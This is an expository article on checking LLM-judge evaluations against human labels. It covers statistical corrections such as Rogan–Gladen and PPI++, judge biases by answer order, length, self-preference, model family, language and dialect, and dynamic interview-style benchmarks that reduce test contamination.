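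An LLM judge is available at any time, but it's a poor substitute for expert ratings here. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. On the five-point rubric, it scored the best model, Fable 5, 0.40 points higher than the experts did (4.54 versus 4.14) and the weakest, Mistral Large, 0.32 points lower (2.72 versus 3.04). Nobody can know its error on a new model without new expert ratings, especially if that model is better than all six.

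### Choosing what people label

Researchers can collect labels faster by asking for a simpler judgement. In the study of legal work, a lawyer took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose between two answers. The researchers had created three levels of quality by giving Claude Opus 4.6 different instructions. Pairwise choices favoured the better answer 67% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54% of the time. But the better answers were also longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. The faster method may therefore introduce a length bias, although longer legal work can also be better.

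A study can also reduce the number of labels it needs by labelling more of the answers where the judge predicts human labels poorly. In an example by Kim, a judge has an r² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. To match 200 human labels, a study needs 33 labels from the easy half and 61 from the hard half, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 for a uniform random sample. The saving reaches 12.9% in Kim's most favourable case and is about 2% when the two r² values are 0.6 and 0.3. This adds no bias if the analyst weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

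Many teams send people only the answers that the judge grades with low confidence. Suppose a judge grades 800 answers with high confidence and gets 5% of them wrong, and grades another 200 with low confidence and gets 40% wrong. People who relabel the 200 will correct 80 errors, but 40 will remain among the 800 that nobody checked. If the judge passed all 40 of those answers when it should have failed them, the score will be four percentage points too high.

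Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this bias by giving every answer some chance of being checked by a person. That chance should rise with the square root of the judge's expected error, so in this example people would check answers the judge is unsure about 2.8 times as often as those it is sure about. If they check 10% of the sure answers, each error they find there counts as ten. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the method needed about 40% of the usual budget for a typical error of five points, but the expensive rater in that test was a language model, not a person. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, favoring uncertain answers was little better than choosing at random, partly because the judge's confidence did not predict its errors well. When a judge is confidently wrong, the few errors that people find get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy.

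*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also lets evaluators check the result as labels come in and stop once it is precise enough. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checking raises the risk of a false conclusion. In simulations, the method needed fewer human labels than the methods it was compared with. It remained valid even when the judges' errors were correlated at about 0.82, or when all the judges failed on the same 8% of items. Its guarantee comes from the random audits, so a bad judge increases the number of labels needed but doesn't bias the result.

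Letting an LLM judge abstain when its confidence is low is riskier if no human labels the answer instead. Dorner and colleagues point out that this can bias a comparison if the judge abstains more often on some models' answers than on others'.

### Debates and judges of judges

*Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScaleEval, in which models debate to produce the reference for checking a judge. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each chose the better of two answers and explained why, then read one another's reasons and could change their choices. A person decided only when the models failed to agree.

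The researchers compared the debate's outcomes with the choices of human experts on four kinds of task and three pairs of models. The two matched 60% to 87% of the time, and 76% on average. GPT-4 Turbo alone averaged 65%. Each of the twelve comparisons covered only about 30 items, and all the models date from 2023.

The debate needs no human work on items where the models agree, so no person sees the errors they share. When a person does decide, they first read the models' arguments, so their verdict is not independent. The reference verdicts can also be biased towards the judges that helped to create them. Chern and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge against the debate's verdicts, and it scored highest, with 78% agreement. That figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo had taken part in the debate. Having people label a random sample of the agreed items would reveal shared errors,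 but it would bring back some of the human work that the debate saves.

Meta-judges, models that grade other judges' verdicts, can remove people from the process altogether. A survey by Silva and colleagues describes a method in which several models score each verdict and discard those below a threshold, which raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test for judges. But the remaining verdicts are probably on easier items, and the comparison becomes unfair if the meta-judge discards more verdicts on one model's answers than on another's. The survey also covers a study in which meta-judges were about as biased as single judges and improved position bias only modestly, and another in which a meta-judge preferred longer verdicts. A meta-judge therefore needs its own check against human labels, including labels on the items whose verdicts it discards.

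## Checking that the judge's errors do not favour one model or group

A judge's mistakes make a comparison of two models unfair only if its error rates on them differ, as the first section showed. Suppose two models each give good answers 60% of the time, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both. Its specificity is 0.7 on the first model's answers but only 0.5 on the second's, perhaps because the second model's mistakes are harder to spot. The judge reports these pass rates:

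first model: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

second model: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%

The second model appears to lead by eight points, although the two are equally good.

Correcting the scores can widen the false gap between the models. An analyst might save money by having people label only the first model's answers and using the resulting error rates for both models, which is called shared calibration. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives the first model 60%, which is right, but gives the second (0.74 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 73%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 13. With the second model's own specificity, the formula would have given (0.74 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 60%.

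The gap grows because shared calibration divides the difference between the raw scores by Youden's J, here 0.6. If the error rates are equal, this is correct, because the judge's errors shrink the true gap by the same factor. But the division also enlarges any false gap.

### How shared calibration can reverse a comparison

Fiedler worked out how large the error can get. If an analyst corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B, the result is off by

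[θ_A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ_A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J_B

where θ_A is A's true pass rate and J_B is the judge's J on model B. A difference in sensitivity does the most harm when A is strong, because most of its answers are good, and a difference in specificity does the most harm when A is weak. A low J magnifies both. PPI++ offers no way around this. Fiedler shows that to give an unbiased result with another model's labels, it would need a weight of 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

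Fiedler recommends reporting ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two models, as a warning sign. In simulations with a true gap of five points and a J of 0.3 on the first model, shared calibration became less accurate as ΔJ grew. At a ΔJ of 0.3, its estimates were less accurate than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed comparatively stable.

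Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key took the place of human labels. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. The biology results were:

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead (95% interval) |
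|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

The estimates are medians, so the leads can differ slightly from the gaps between the first two columns. The wrong model leads under both the raw scores and the shared correction, and both intervals exclude a tie.

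Most of the problem was in the judge's sensitivity. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was poor on both, at 0.40 and 0.35. This gives a J of 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma, and the interval for the difference is far from zero, so the difference in J did reveal the problem. However, some of the judge's errors may have been reasonable. It was instructed to check whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key records only whether the final letter was right. If the judge rejected a right letter because the reasoning behind it was bad, it followed its instructions but was still marked wrong.

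PPI++ found the right winner but estimated its lead at about three times its true size, with an interval that excludes the true value. This is probably because PPI++ gives almost no weight to a judge with such a low J and relies on the labels instead. Gemma seems to have done better on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest, and Qwen worse. Fiedler got almost the same overestimate, 13.3 points, with a different judge but the same labels, which supports this explanation.

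A small ΔJ doesn't prove that sharing labels is safe. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but Gemma trailed by 4.6 points on the raw scores and by 8.9 after shared calibration. PPI++ with separate labels estimated Gemma's lead at −0.7 points, with an interval that included the true value of +0.3.

ΔJ can also be zero when the judge's error rates differ greatly between models. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and the reverse on another. J is 0.6 for both, but if both models have a true pass rate of 60%, the judge gives them pass rates of 66% and 46%. Something similar happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma and 0.80 on Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but Gemma's true lead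 of 1.2 points grew to 9.3 in the raw scores and 20.8 after shared calibration. Analysts should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Answer order

One cause of unequal errors is the order in which a judge reads two answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51% of the time in first place and 24% in second. Order mattered much less when one model was clearly better. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46% of the pairs from Vicuna and ChatGPT, but on only 5% of the pairs from Vicuna and the weaker Alpaca-13B.

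Wang and colleagues proposed three remedies. The judge explains its reasons before it gives scores, and does so several times. It also sees each pair in both orders, and the analyst averages the scores. Finally, people decide the cases on which the judge is least consistent. To find them, the analyst collects six verdicts on each pair, three in each order, and calculates their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

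where p is the share of verdicts that are wins, ties or losses. Six identical verdicts have an entropy of 0, while three wins and three losses have an entropy of 0.69. The 20% of pairs with the highest entropy go to human raters.

The first two remedies raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human raters from 52.7% to 62.5%. Sending 16 of the 80 pairs to people raised it to 73.8%, slightly above the 71.7% for an average rater, and cost $23 instead of $30. But the verdicts on those 16 pairs were right by definition, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy against the same human majority that supplied them. The percentages imply that people corrected nine errors among the 16 pairs, whereas a random 16 would have contained about six. The entropy rule was therefore useful, but 21 of the other 64 verdicts were still wrong. If a judge wrongly favours one model in both orders,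 the entropy is zero and the pair is not sent to a person.

These judges are long out of date, but the order of the answers still affects later ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from four families released in 2024 as judges. They picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma 2 did so in 79%. Random choice can't explain this, since a judge that tossed a coin would change its verdict only half the time.

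Showing the judge every pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't recover the information lost when the verdict depends on the order. If the analyst counts reversed verdicts as ties, a judge that reverses its verdict on 55% of pairs can show a real difference between the models only on the other 45%.

### Length

Recent judges rank longer answers higher, as older ones did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustments for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated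 consultations with patients, the figure was between 1.7 and 3 places.

A longer medical answer may be more complete, so higher scores for longer answers are not by themselves evidence of error. But if the judge scores long answers higher than human raters do, and agrees with them about short ones, it is giving credit for length that people would not give. An analyst can check this by comparing the judge's average error on the longest and shortest thirds of the human-labelled answers.

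### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

It is hard to measure whether a judge favours its own answers, because those answers may really be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answer above 99% of its competitors' answers, but the other models usually ranked that answer first too. To control for the quality of the answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

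All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7, near the middle of the list. About an eighth of the 1.22-place average results from the way ranks are compared, because a judge that moves its own answer up also moves other models' answers down.

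Hiding the models' names, as evaluators often do, doesn't prevent this bias. It was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them on the same 200 questions. Leaving out the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges probably respond to a style or kind of reasoning that resembles their own.

The study doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for its own answers might reflect real strengths that the other judges' scores did not, and the researchers' review by physicians is still incomplete. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes settling such questions by measuring self-preference as the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and a trusted "gold" judgement of the same answer. Human ratings can supply that judgement, but their accuracy depends on how well the raters can judge the answers.

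Judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues used judges from four families, none of which graded its own answers, though each graded those of another model in its family. The table shows how often a family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win:

| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
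| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Comparing different judges on the same family's answers, as in the table, shows that the Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias. Comparing how each judge rates its own family's answers with how it rates the others' would give the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none. But this measure mostly reflects the quality of the answers, because Qwen wrote the best ones and Yi the worst.

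Human labels helped rule out quality as the explanation for the judges' preference for their own model family. Two raters labelled 400 pairs and agreed on 266 of them. When Awuni and colleagues added these labels to their statistical model, the estimated family preference hardly changed. The raters' kappa was only 0.48, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed. Familiarity may partly explain the preference, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

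Only some judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama 3 8B even scored its own answers too low. In Fiedler's biology test, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, underrated Gemma 3 by ten points. GPT-5 seemed to slightly favour work done with GPT models in the earlier study of user expectations, but that study was too small to add much evidence either way.

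A sensible precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't being compared, or a panel with equal numbers from each family. Changing the make-up of Awuni and colleagues' panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes relative to a balanced panel. But the judges on a balanced panel can still all favour long answers, and an outside judge can still make more errors on one model's answers than on another's. Detecting such unequal error rates requires human labels for each model's answers.

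### Languages

A judge can also be unfair to speakers of a language if it scores the same answer differently in that language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using questions and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four LLM judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Four reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences as a number, followed a similar pattern. Scores were generally higher for languages with less web text.

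The standard check, pairwise accuracy, doesn't reveal this bias because it measures how often the better of two answers gets the higher score. Adding half a point to every Hindi answer wouldn't change it. On a set of safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% of the time in Ukrainian. With the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the highest and lowest acceptance rates across languages differed by 14 to 33 percentage points.

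These gaps cancel out when two models answer in the same mix of languages and the judge is equally lenient with both. They distort the result when one model replies to Hindi questions in English, or when a developer wants to know whether a model works as well in Hindi as in English.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the scores were unequal, but not which of them matched native speakers' views. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared the scores that GPT-5.2 and native speakers of ten African languages gave to the same language lessons. The speakers usually gave higher scores, and the differences were larger for some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. So an analyst can't assume the direction of the bias, because a judge may give higher scores in a language with little web text than in English and still give lower scores than the people who speak it.

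*METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) provides a good design for such a check. For each of ten languages, it collected 100 summaries and had three trained native speakers rate every one. GPT-4's agreement with the raters varied by language, and the amount of training data did not fully explain the variation. In Swahili, GPT-4 agreed with the raters' pooled labels as well as the raters agreed with one another on three of the five criteria, although pooling the labels gave it an advantage. Task difficulty also matters. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges only had to decide whether a model had complied with a request or refused it. They matched human raters more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did noticeably worse in Igbo.

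Few studies check the judge in every language they use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels, but sometimes in only one of the languages. One team built a judge of conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where good ones already existed. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that used judges to grade answers in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

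### Dialects and informal writing

The evidence on dialect bias is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were, on average, about four percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences for text in African American Language. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same correct answer in both. Eight gave the two versions significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the standard version scored higher for algorithms, and the African American version scored higher for logic and planning.

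A single correction for dialect would therefore be wrong for some tasks. Averaging over the tasks would not show that the judge is fair either, because biases in opposite directions would cancel out while still affecting individual users.

Comparing texts side by side may increase dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated tweets in African American English more negatively than standard English versions with the same meaning, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Grading answers is a different task, so pairwise judges may not share this bias, but the result is a reason to test them for it.

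Judges that grade students can be unfair in similar ways. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models took off the most marks for informal language in maths, programming and essay tasks, even when instructed not to. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found a consistent difference in a model's scores for English essays by writers with different first languages, which did not show in the overall accuracy figures. That difference might reflect bias or real differences in proficiency. An analyst needs to know which before correcting for it, since correcting for real differences would itself be unfair.

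An LLM judge can agree well with human raters on replies to dialect speakers. In *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese voice assistants, separate panels of three people rated replies to speakers of five dialects. A GPT judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the raters' averages. This figure combines all five dialects, so agreement could still be poor on one of them.

### Whose ratings form the reference

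A judge's measured error rates depend on who the raters are. Suppose 80% of the raters come from group A and 20% from group B, and they check 100 replies from a chatbot for offensive content. Group A finds 20 of them offensive, and group B finds the same 20 and 10 more offensive. The majority label will follow group A, so a judge that flags exactly those 20 replies will appear to make no errors, even though it misses a third of the replies that group B finds offensive.

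This can also distort a comparison of models. If a second chatbot gives the same 20 offensive replies but none of the 10 that offend only group B, the judge will give both chatbots the same score, although group B would rate the second one ten points higher. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people won't reveal the difference. The analyst has to calculate the judge's error rates against each group's labels separately, or use the group-wise AltRA-Test described earlier.

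When groups of raters disagree, whose view should count depends on what the score is for, and a statistical correction can't settle that. A company that wants to avoid offending any large group of its users might use the strictest group's labels, while a score for overall satisfaction might weight each group by its share of users. The multilingual survey recommends that researchers state which population their raters represent, along with the raters' language skills and expertise. Ratings from people who don't know a dialect are a poor basis for deciding whether a judge treats it fairly.

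### A procedure for checking fairness

The following steps bring together Fiedler's reporting advice and the evidence on groups:

1. List every comparison that the report will make, between models, languages or groups of users. Draw a random sample of answers for each model and group, and hide the models' names from the raters. Record who the raters are.
2. Calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model and group, with confidence intervals. For scores on a scale, use the average difference between the judge's score and the human score.
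3. Calculate the differences in these figures between models and between groups, again with intervals.
4. Correct each model's score with its own labels, preferably with PPI++. If the models answered the same questions, keep their answers to each question together when calculating the interval for the gap.
5. Report the raw and corrected gaps, and say which labels the correction used. Base the conclusion on the corrected gap and its interval.

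The two equally good models from the start of this section each have 5,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. About 80 of each model's labelled answers are bad, which gives the 0.20 difference in specificity a margin of error of 0.15, so the check will probably detect it. After separate PPI++ corrections, the expected gap between the models is zero, with a margin of error of about eight points. The analyst should drop the claim that the second model leads by eight points, but can't claim that the two are equally good.

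Showing that a judge is fair takes many more labels than catching one that is badly unfair. If the judge's specificity were 0.7 on one model and 0.6 on the other, we would usually miss the difference with 200 labels per model, although it would create a false gap of four points between the models' scores. Even if the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both models, we would need about 3,400 labels per model to measure the difference in its bias to within two points.

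The number of labels needed grows quickly as groups are added. Three models and four languages make 12 combinations, which require 2,400 labels at 200 each. We learn little from a small sample split among many models. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, rated 100 texts, but only 9 to 23 from each model. With a limited budget, it's better to label enough answers for the most important comparisons and make no claims about the others.

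If the error rates clearly differ, or J is close to zero for any model, the analyst should not rank the models on the judge's scores. Enough human labels may still support a ranking on their own. Otherwise, the report can give each model's corrected score with its interval, without ranking the models. The same applies to languages and dialects. If researchers have checked a judge only in English, its scores cannot support a claim that a model serves Yoruba speakers as well as English speakers.

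## Checking evaluations whose questions are generated or changed

On a fixed test, every model answers the same questions, and people have usually read them. Dynamic evaluation can remove both safeguards, because a language model may generate thousands of questions that nobody reads or give each model different questions. Using new or changed questions reduces the advantage of models whose training data included the original test, but people have to check the questions as well as the grades.

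### How the questions change

The simplest method is to rewrite existing questions. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, GPT-4o replaces a number in a maths problem with a letter. In one problem, a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups of flour, and the model must work out how much two five-pound cakes need. GPT-4o replaces 1.5 with y, so the answer changes from 7.5 to 5y, and a model that has memorized "7.5" gets it wrong.

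A second method is to generate a whole new test. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) summarized the topics of four existing benchmarks and had language models write 16,669 new questions from the summaries. The subjects were computer science, maths, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people know and think).

Rewritten and generated questions can be the same for every model. In an interview they differ, because each question depends on the model's last answer. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, developed an early interview method, which the FreeEval toolkit also offers. The model under test is called the candidate. A second model, the interactor, asks the questions, and a third, the evaluator, is the judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4 was both interactor and evaluator. An interview works as follows:

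1. The system draws questions from an existing benchmark and drops any that the interactor or evaluator gets wrong. The experiments used 200 questions per benchmark.
2. The candidate answers a benchmark question.
3. The interactor reads the question and the candidate's answer, then asks a follow-up question that requires related knowledge.
4. The evaluator scores the candidate's reply from 1 to 4 on accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and also gives an overall score.
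5. The interactor asks another question, for up to five rounds. The evaluator ends the interview early if a reply is empty, off topic or made up.

The first step keeps GPT-4 from grading material it doesn't understand, but it also removes every question that another model could have answered better than GPT-4.

The final score is a weighted average of the scores from n rounds:

KIEval score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(−i/n)

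In a five-round interview, the first reply counts 2.2 times as much as the last. The weights and the early stopping seem to help, since the correlation with human scores fell from 0.77 to 0.69 without them.

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added adaptive difficulty. The system gives the model three benchmark questions, then retrieves related passages from a collection of reference texts and uses them to write up to three more. These are easy, medium or hard depending on how well the model has done so far.

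### Does the advantage of having seen the test disappear?

All three interview studies tested this by deliberately training models on test questions. Yu and colleagues made three versions of Llama 2 7B and tested them on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The version with no exposure to the test scored 52.8%, the version exposed to it during fine-tuning scored 69.8%, and the version exposed to it during pretraining scored 76.8%. The order was reversed in interviews, where their KIEval scores were 66.3, 56.1 and 51.2 respectively.

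The next table shows how many points models gained from having seen the test. For *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, the table covers the four pairs of models whose training differed only in whether it included the test questions.

| Study and test | Gain on the original questions | Gain on the changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 17 and 24 | −10 and −15 |
| *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, MATH | 36 to 68 | 4 to 16 |
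| Shi and colleagues, MedQA | 5 to 20 | −7 to 0 |
| Shi and colleagues, MultiHop-RAG | 33 to 43 | −6 to 6 |

This is strong evidence that changing the questions removes most of the advantage. Light rewriting leaves some of it, perhaps because a model can reuse the steps of a memorized solution. Some of the remaining gain may also be real learning, since models learn something about the subject from practice problems.

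The negative numbers are harder to interpret. If interviews only removed the unfair advantage, the contaminated models would score about the same as the clean one. Yu and colleagues observed that the contaminated models drifted off topic and kept repeating wrong claims, so the extra training may have damaged their ability to hold a conversation. In JudgeAgent, harder questions may explain part of the drop. If the questions adapted to each model as usual, the contaminated models would have received harder ones because they had answered more of the original questions correctly.

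Dynamic evaluation can also help where contamination detectors fail. Min-K% Prob, one of the detectors in FreeEval, flagged a test item as more suspicious than an unseen one in 89% of comparisons when the test was in Llama 2's pretraining data. When the test was in the fine-tuning data, it did so in only 54% of comparisons, hardly better than guessing.

A lower score on changed questions doesn't show that a model had seen the originals. All six models in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* did worse on the rewritten maths problems. GPT-4o fell from 55% to 44%, and GPT-3.5 from 16% to 8%. The new problems may have been harder, and the interviewer marked the reasoning as well as the final answer.

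A high test score paired with a low interview score is also ambiguous. Yi-6B, a small model, beat GPT-3.5 by 72% to 51% on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, but it scored 56 to GPT-3.5's 83 in the KIEval interview on the same material. Yu and colleagues suspected contamination, though a model that knows the material but is bad at conversation would produce the same pattern.

### Different questions for different models

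A comparison is unfair if one model gets harder questions than another. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, the interviewer asks a model that solved a problem to explain its reasoning, and asks a model that failed about the concept or calculation it got wrong. On follow-ups to maths problems they had failed, GPT-3.5 answered 56% correctly and GPT-4o only 17%, probably because GPT-4o, the stronger model, failed only the hardest problems and therefore got the hardest follow-ups. The researchers write that follow-ups are meant to give insight into a model's behaviour, not to compare accuracy directly.

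Adaptive difficulty makes raw accuracy even less comparable. JudgeAgent awards 1 point for a correct answer to an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one. It then chooses the next question by the average score so far. The next question is easy if the average is at most 0.5, medium if it is above 0.5 but at most 1, and hard if it is above 1. Questions without a difficulty label count as medium.

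Suppose model A gets all three opening questions right and model B gets one right. A averages 1.5 points, so its next question is hard, while B averages 0.5, so its next question is easy. A then answers one of three hard questions correctly. B answers an easy and a medium question correctly, then fails a medium one. B gets 67% of these follow-ups right and A gets 33%, but A has the higher average score over all six questions, 1.08 points against 0.67.

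Whether that is fair depends on the points. Shi and colleagues derived them from simple rules, such as making one easy and one hard answer together worth two medium ones. They did not measure how hard the generated questions were, and a question counts as "hard" only because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to write a hard one.

Adaptive exams for people usually avoid this problem by using questions whose difficulty is known from earlier test-takers. New questions have no earlier test-takers, but their difficulty can be estimated by giving them to a fixed panel of other models. Suppose the panel passes 70% of the questions that model A received and 80% of those that model B received. If A passed 75% and B passed 80%, A did better than the panel and B matched it, even though B has the higher raw score. Raters can check the panel's estimates by judging which of two questions is harder, one from each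 interview, without knowing which model received which.

A test built from one model's mistakes is useful for finding that model's faults, but it can make comparisons with other models unfair. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, a system that builds a benchmark from a short description of what the user wants to test. The system can also analyse one model's wrong answers, write new questions that exploit the same weaknesses and test the model again. If another model takes the resulting test, it has an advantage because the questions were not designed around its weaknesses. For a fair comparison, the designers should use the mistakes of all the models equally, or those of models outside the comparison.

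### Faulty questions

A generated question may be ambiguous, impossible to answer or paired with the wrong answer. Such faults add noise, and they can also favor one model over another. Suppose 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and two models each get 90% of the other questions right. If one model makes the same mistakes as the question writer on the faulty questions, it will score 90.5%, while a model that answers them correctly will be marked wrong and score 85.5%.

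Zheng and colleagues used automatic checks, including an LLM judge of question quality, to remove about 11% of the generated questions. Among the six models that wrote questions for every subject, the share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next.

They also had two people independently audit 150 questions, 25 from each of the six models. For the 146 questions with complete labels, the raters agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a question had a fatal flaw. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five questions, or 3.4%. The figures imply these counts:

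| | Second rater: flaw | Second rater: no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: flaw | 1 | 4 in these two |
| First rater: no flaw | cells together | 141 |

The raters agreed on 142 questions, 141 of which neither had flagged. They agreed on only one of the five questions that at least one of them flagged.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 3.4%. If some of the four disputed flags were mistakes, it is lower. If all the flags were right, each rater missed several flaws that the other caught, and there are probably others that both missed. For instance, if each rater flagged three questions and they missed flaws independently, we would expect about nine flawed questions in the sample instead of five. Sampling error alone puts the 95% interval at 1.5% to 7.8%. The sample was also stratified by quality, so the rate needs weighting before it can describe the full set.

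The raters' scores from 1 to 5 were even less consistent. Alpha was 0.02 for whether the answer key was correct and −0.88 for ambiguity. The negative value means that the raters disagreed far more than chance would produce, perhaps because one of them used the scale very differently. Zheng and colleagues set these scores aside and relied on the fatal-flaw labels. In a better audit, both raters would solve each question before seeing the key. An expert would then settle every disagreement and recheck a random sample of the questions that both raters accepted.

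In a larger review, Xiong and colleagues checked 16 benchmarks built by their system, which covered images, sounds and text and had 200 questions each. Two people independently labelled 50 questions from each benchmark, and a question failed if either person rejected it. On average, 99.1% of these questions passed the check that the evidence supported them, and 99.6% passed the check that they tested the intended skill. Reviewers also checked the answers to all 3,200 questions and found 98.2% correct, leaving about 59 wrong.

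These results are good, but a perfect score on a small sample doesn't rule out faulty questions in the rest of the benchmark. Eleven of the benchmarks had no failures for evidence among their 50 sampled questions. A benchmark in which 6% of questions are faulty would still produce such a sample about one time in twenty.

Model scores can also help reviewers choose which questions to check. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than models that do badly. If the reverse happens, the answer key may be wrong. In BenchBench, 7% to 12% of questions showed this reversed pattern, depending on which model wrote them. Reviewers can read all such questions in addition to a random sample, but they can use only the random sample to estimate how many questions are faulty.

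### The interviewer's conduct

An interviewer can also treat models unfairly by giving one better hints or by criticizing a correct answer. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Qwen2.5-Math led Llama 3.1 70B by 30% to 25% on the first attempt at the rewritten maths problems, but after two rounds of feedback Llama led by 55% to 48%. Llama may be better at using feedback, or GPT-4o, the interviewer, may have given it more useful hints.

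Four of the study's authors checked samples of what the interviewers wrote. The table shows how often they found it acceptable:

| Interviewer | Rewritten questions | Feedback | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 73.5% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 58.1% | 62% |

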